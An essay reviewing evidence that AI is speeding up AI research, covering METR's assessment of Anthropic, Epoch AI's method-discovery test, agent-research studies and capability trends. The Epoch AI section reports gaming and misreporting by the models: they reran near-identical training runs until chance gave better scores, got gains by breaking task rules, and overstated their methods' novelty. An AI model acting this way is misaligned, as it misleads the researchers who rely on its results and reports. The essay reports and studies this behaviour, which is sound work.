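Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled what a rise in code output implies about research. In one limiting case, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then only double their research output. It could only double the amount of code too, because they would have no use for more. So a 45-fold rise must include a lot of code that wasn't worth writing when coding took longer. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made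 Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises the same problem with claims about staff productivity, since people may use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

OpenAI's figures have similar limits. The Decoder reports that tokens produced per OpenAI researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. The Luna example is more useful evidence because the work clearly needed doing. But companies choose which successes to announce, and METR warned in July 2026 that this makes such reports hard to generalise from.

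### Can AI find new methods?

AI can speed up software progress by itself only if it finds methods sooner than people would. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by Epoch AI. Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time and had to invent a post-training technique better than a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen this invention and had no internet access to look it up.

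GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for training time and leaving out gains that came from breaking the task's rules. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated how new and useful the methods were. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training but still didn't fully match it, so the difficulty was partly in carrying out a good idea.

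In a broader test, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one question each. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

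The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human researchers. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and answered criticism by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. But a second run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went wrong in much the same ways.

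A third study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), found the opposite. Agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip, and then the agents got a score and could try again.

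The best methods also worked on a test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents beat the best human idea in all seven areas where human researchers had proposed ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea, but they couldn't try it out and improve it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which favours lucky scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison between the agents and the researchers.

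Quick, automatic scoring explains much of the contrast with Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer. It doesn't explain Epoch AI's result, because those agents also had scores to improve. But they were compared with a much harder human standard, a finished method rather than an untested proposal. Chen and colleagues measured safer behaviour, so their study doesn't directly estimate gains in compute efficiency.

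The NanoGPT speedrun is an intermediate case. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete in a version of it without internet access. None found a fundamentally new method, but Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models because they chose better experiments and were more careful with noisy results.

Anthropic has tested this kind of judgement at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude's choice of next step held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. A system that cannot complete a research project alone can therefore still speed up a team whose members choose the question and notice when the project has gone wrong.

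### What the capability trends show

METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 (about 3.6× a year), and every 131 days since 2023 (about 6.9× a year). But the measure has become much less useful for the newest models. In June 2026, METR found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated certain runs. Discarding those runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR doesn't consider that a robust measurement, so the time horizon is only weak evidence of whether progress sped up during 2026.

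The ECI still distinguishes between the newest models. Its frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in late October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's 169, a gain that would take more than four months at 14 points a year.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, so the record rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year. This may be a further acceleration, but a rate based on two models is unreliable. Epoch AI also changed the index's statistical method in November.

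The earlier speed-up began around 2024, when AI led almost none of the research, so AI can't have caused most of it. Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models, which brought both a one-off jump in performance and a faster rate of improvement. The question for 2026 is whether progress has accelerated again.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff examined Anthropic's benchmark results, training compute, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They relied partly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes models the company hasn't released.

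METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

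When METR included models from other developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look too fast. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

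Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

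### More reinforcement learning, more compute or AI's own work?

Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the acceleration. METR thinks factors other than AI's own work contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. But Epoch AI had judged in September 2025 that developers couldn't keep scaling up reinforcement learning at its early pace for much more than a year. If reinforcement learning explained all of the acceleration, progress should have begun to slow by now, and the November record shows no sign of that. This is weak evidence, because better training environments could sustain the gains, and AI may be helping to build them.

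The switch to reasoning models doesn't seem to explain METR's result either. The recent AECI trend is about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 points a year for the earlier period. If the AECI and the ECI use similar units, then before its progress sped up, Anthropic was already improving as fast as the industry has in the reasoning era.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but a single jump in model size is harder to rule out as part of it. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that it also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. METR argues against a jump alone. If there was both a jump and a steeper trend, progress did accelerate, but part of the past year's gain wouldn't repeat unless Anthropic made another such jump.

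AI is therefore the most likely cause of a good part of the acceleration, though the public evidence doesn't establish METR's 80%. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, considers the doubling the most important evidence about AI risk in the last couple of years. She thinks it meets a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which requires that overall progress has doubled in speed and that AI is plausibly the reason. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

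### From faster progress to faster software

If overall progress doubles in speed while training compute grows at its old rate, software progress must have more than doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts its speed-up at 2.5 to 3 times. We can get the same range from the share of normal progress, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), that comes from compute:

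software speed-up = (overall speed-up − compute share) / (1 − compute share)

A compute share of one-third gives 2.5, and a share of one-half gives 3. Cotra then assumes that research labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so speeding up software progress by a given factor requires researchers to work faster by the square of that factor. Davidson and Houlden make a similar assumption about faster thinking. The table applies both steps to several estimates of the overall speed-up.

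| Overall speed-up | Where it comes from | Software speed-up | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | METR, low end | 1.5× to 1.6× | 2× to 3× |
| 1.4× | METR, all developers' models | 1.6× to 1.8× | 3× |
| 2× | METR, central estimate | 2.5× to 3× | 6× to 9× |
| 3× | METR, high end | 4× to 5× | 16× to 25× |

These figures are based on the assumption that AI caused all of the acceleration. If other causes accounted for a fifth of it, the researcher speed-up in the central case would be about 5 to 7 times.

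Cotra estimates about 10 times for today, because faster progress also uses up the easy improvements faster, so researchers need ever more help to keep up the pace. Anthropic's staff report a similar speed-up, about 12 times, but their figure may be unreliable. In May 2026, METR judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, the way it framed the questions, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

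The result has some bearing on the dispute about experiment compute. In the previous section's calculation, an elasticity of 0.5 capped software progress at twice its present speed, and 2.5 to 3 times is already above that cap. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument are wrong, but that compute could still hold research back later. The comparison with the cap is not a clean test, because the cap assumes a fixed stock of chips and Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing 4× a year.

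Davidson also points out that the evidence matters for a software intelligence explosion even if one doubts AI's role. If AI did little to speed up the researchers, each unit of research must have produced more progress than he thought. Either way, one part of the feedback loop is stronger than he had assumed. He updated strongly towards AI automating its own research soon, but only moderately towards progress accelerating after that.

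AI Futures Project changed its forecasts more sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 moved the date later, because it implied slower growth. Both dates depend heavily on METR's findings about a single company.

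### A direct measurement of effective compute

We can't tell how fast effective compute is growing from faster growth in a capability score alone. At about 10 ECI points per OOM, 29 points a year would be 2.9 OOMs, up from 1.5. If training compute contributed 0.7 OOMs a year in both periods, software progress would have gone from about 7× a year to about 160× a year.

The second figure is more than three times the top of Anson Ho's 80% interval, which is a reason to distrust the conversion. The 10-point estimate comes from LLaMA models much weaker than today's, and Anthropic's index may use different units from Epoch AI's.

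A company could avoid the conversion by taking its best training recipe from each quarter, training models with each one at several levels of compute, and recording how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same scores. On the figures above, that requirement would have halved about every four months before the acceleration and about every seven weeks after it, a difference that should be visible within a year. Using several levels of compute would show whether the gains depend on scale, and using tests that the developers hadn't trained for would guard against counting gains that exist only on familiar benchmarks.

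This would also give an earlier signal than the ECI or the time horizon. METR calls those lagging measures because they show an improvement only once it is in a finished model. To work out how much of the improvement came from AI, the company would also have to record how many people worked on each recipe and how much compute they used for experiments.
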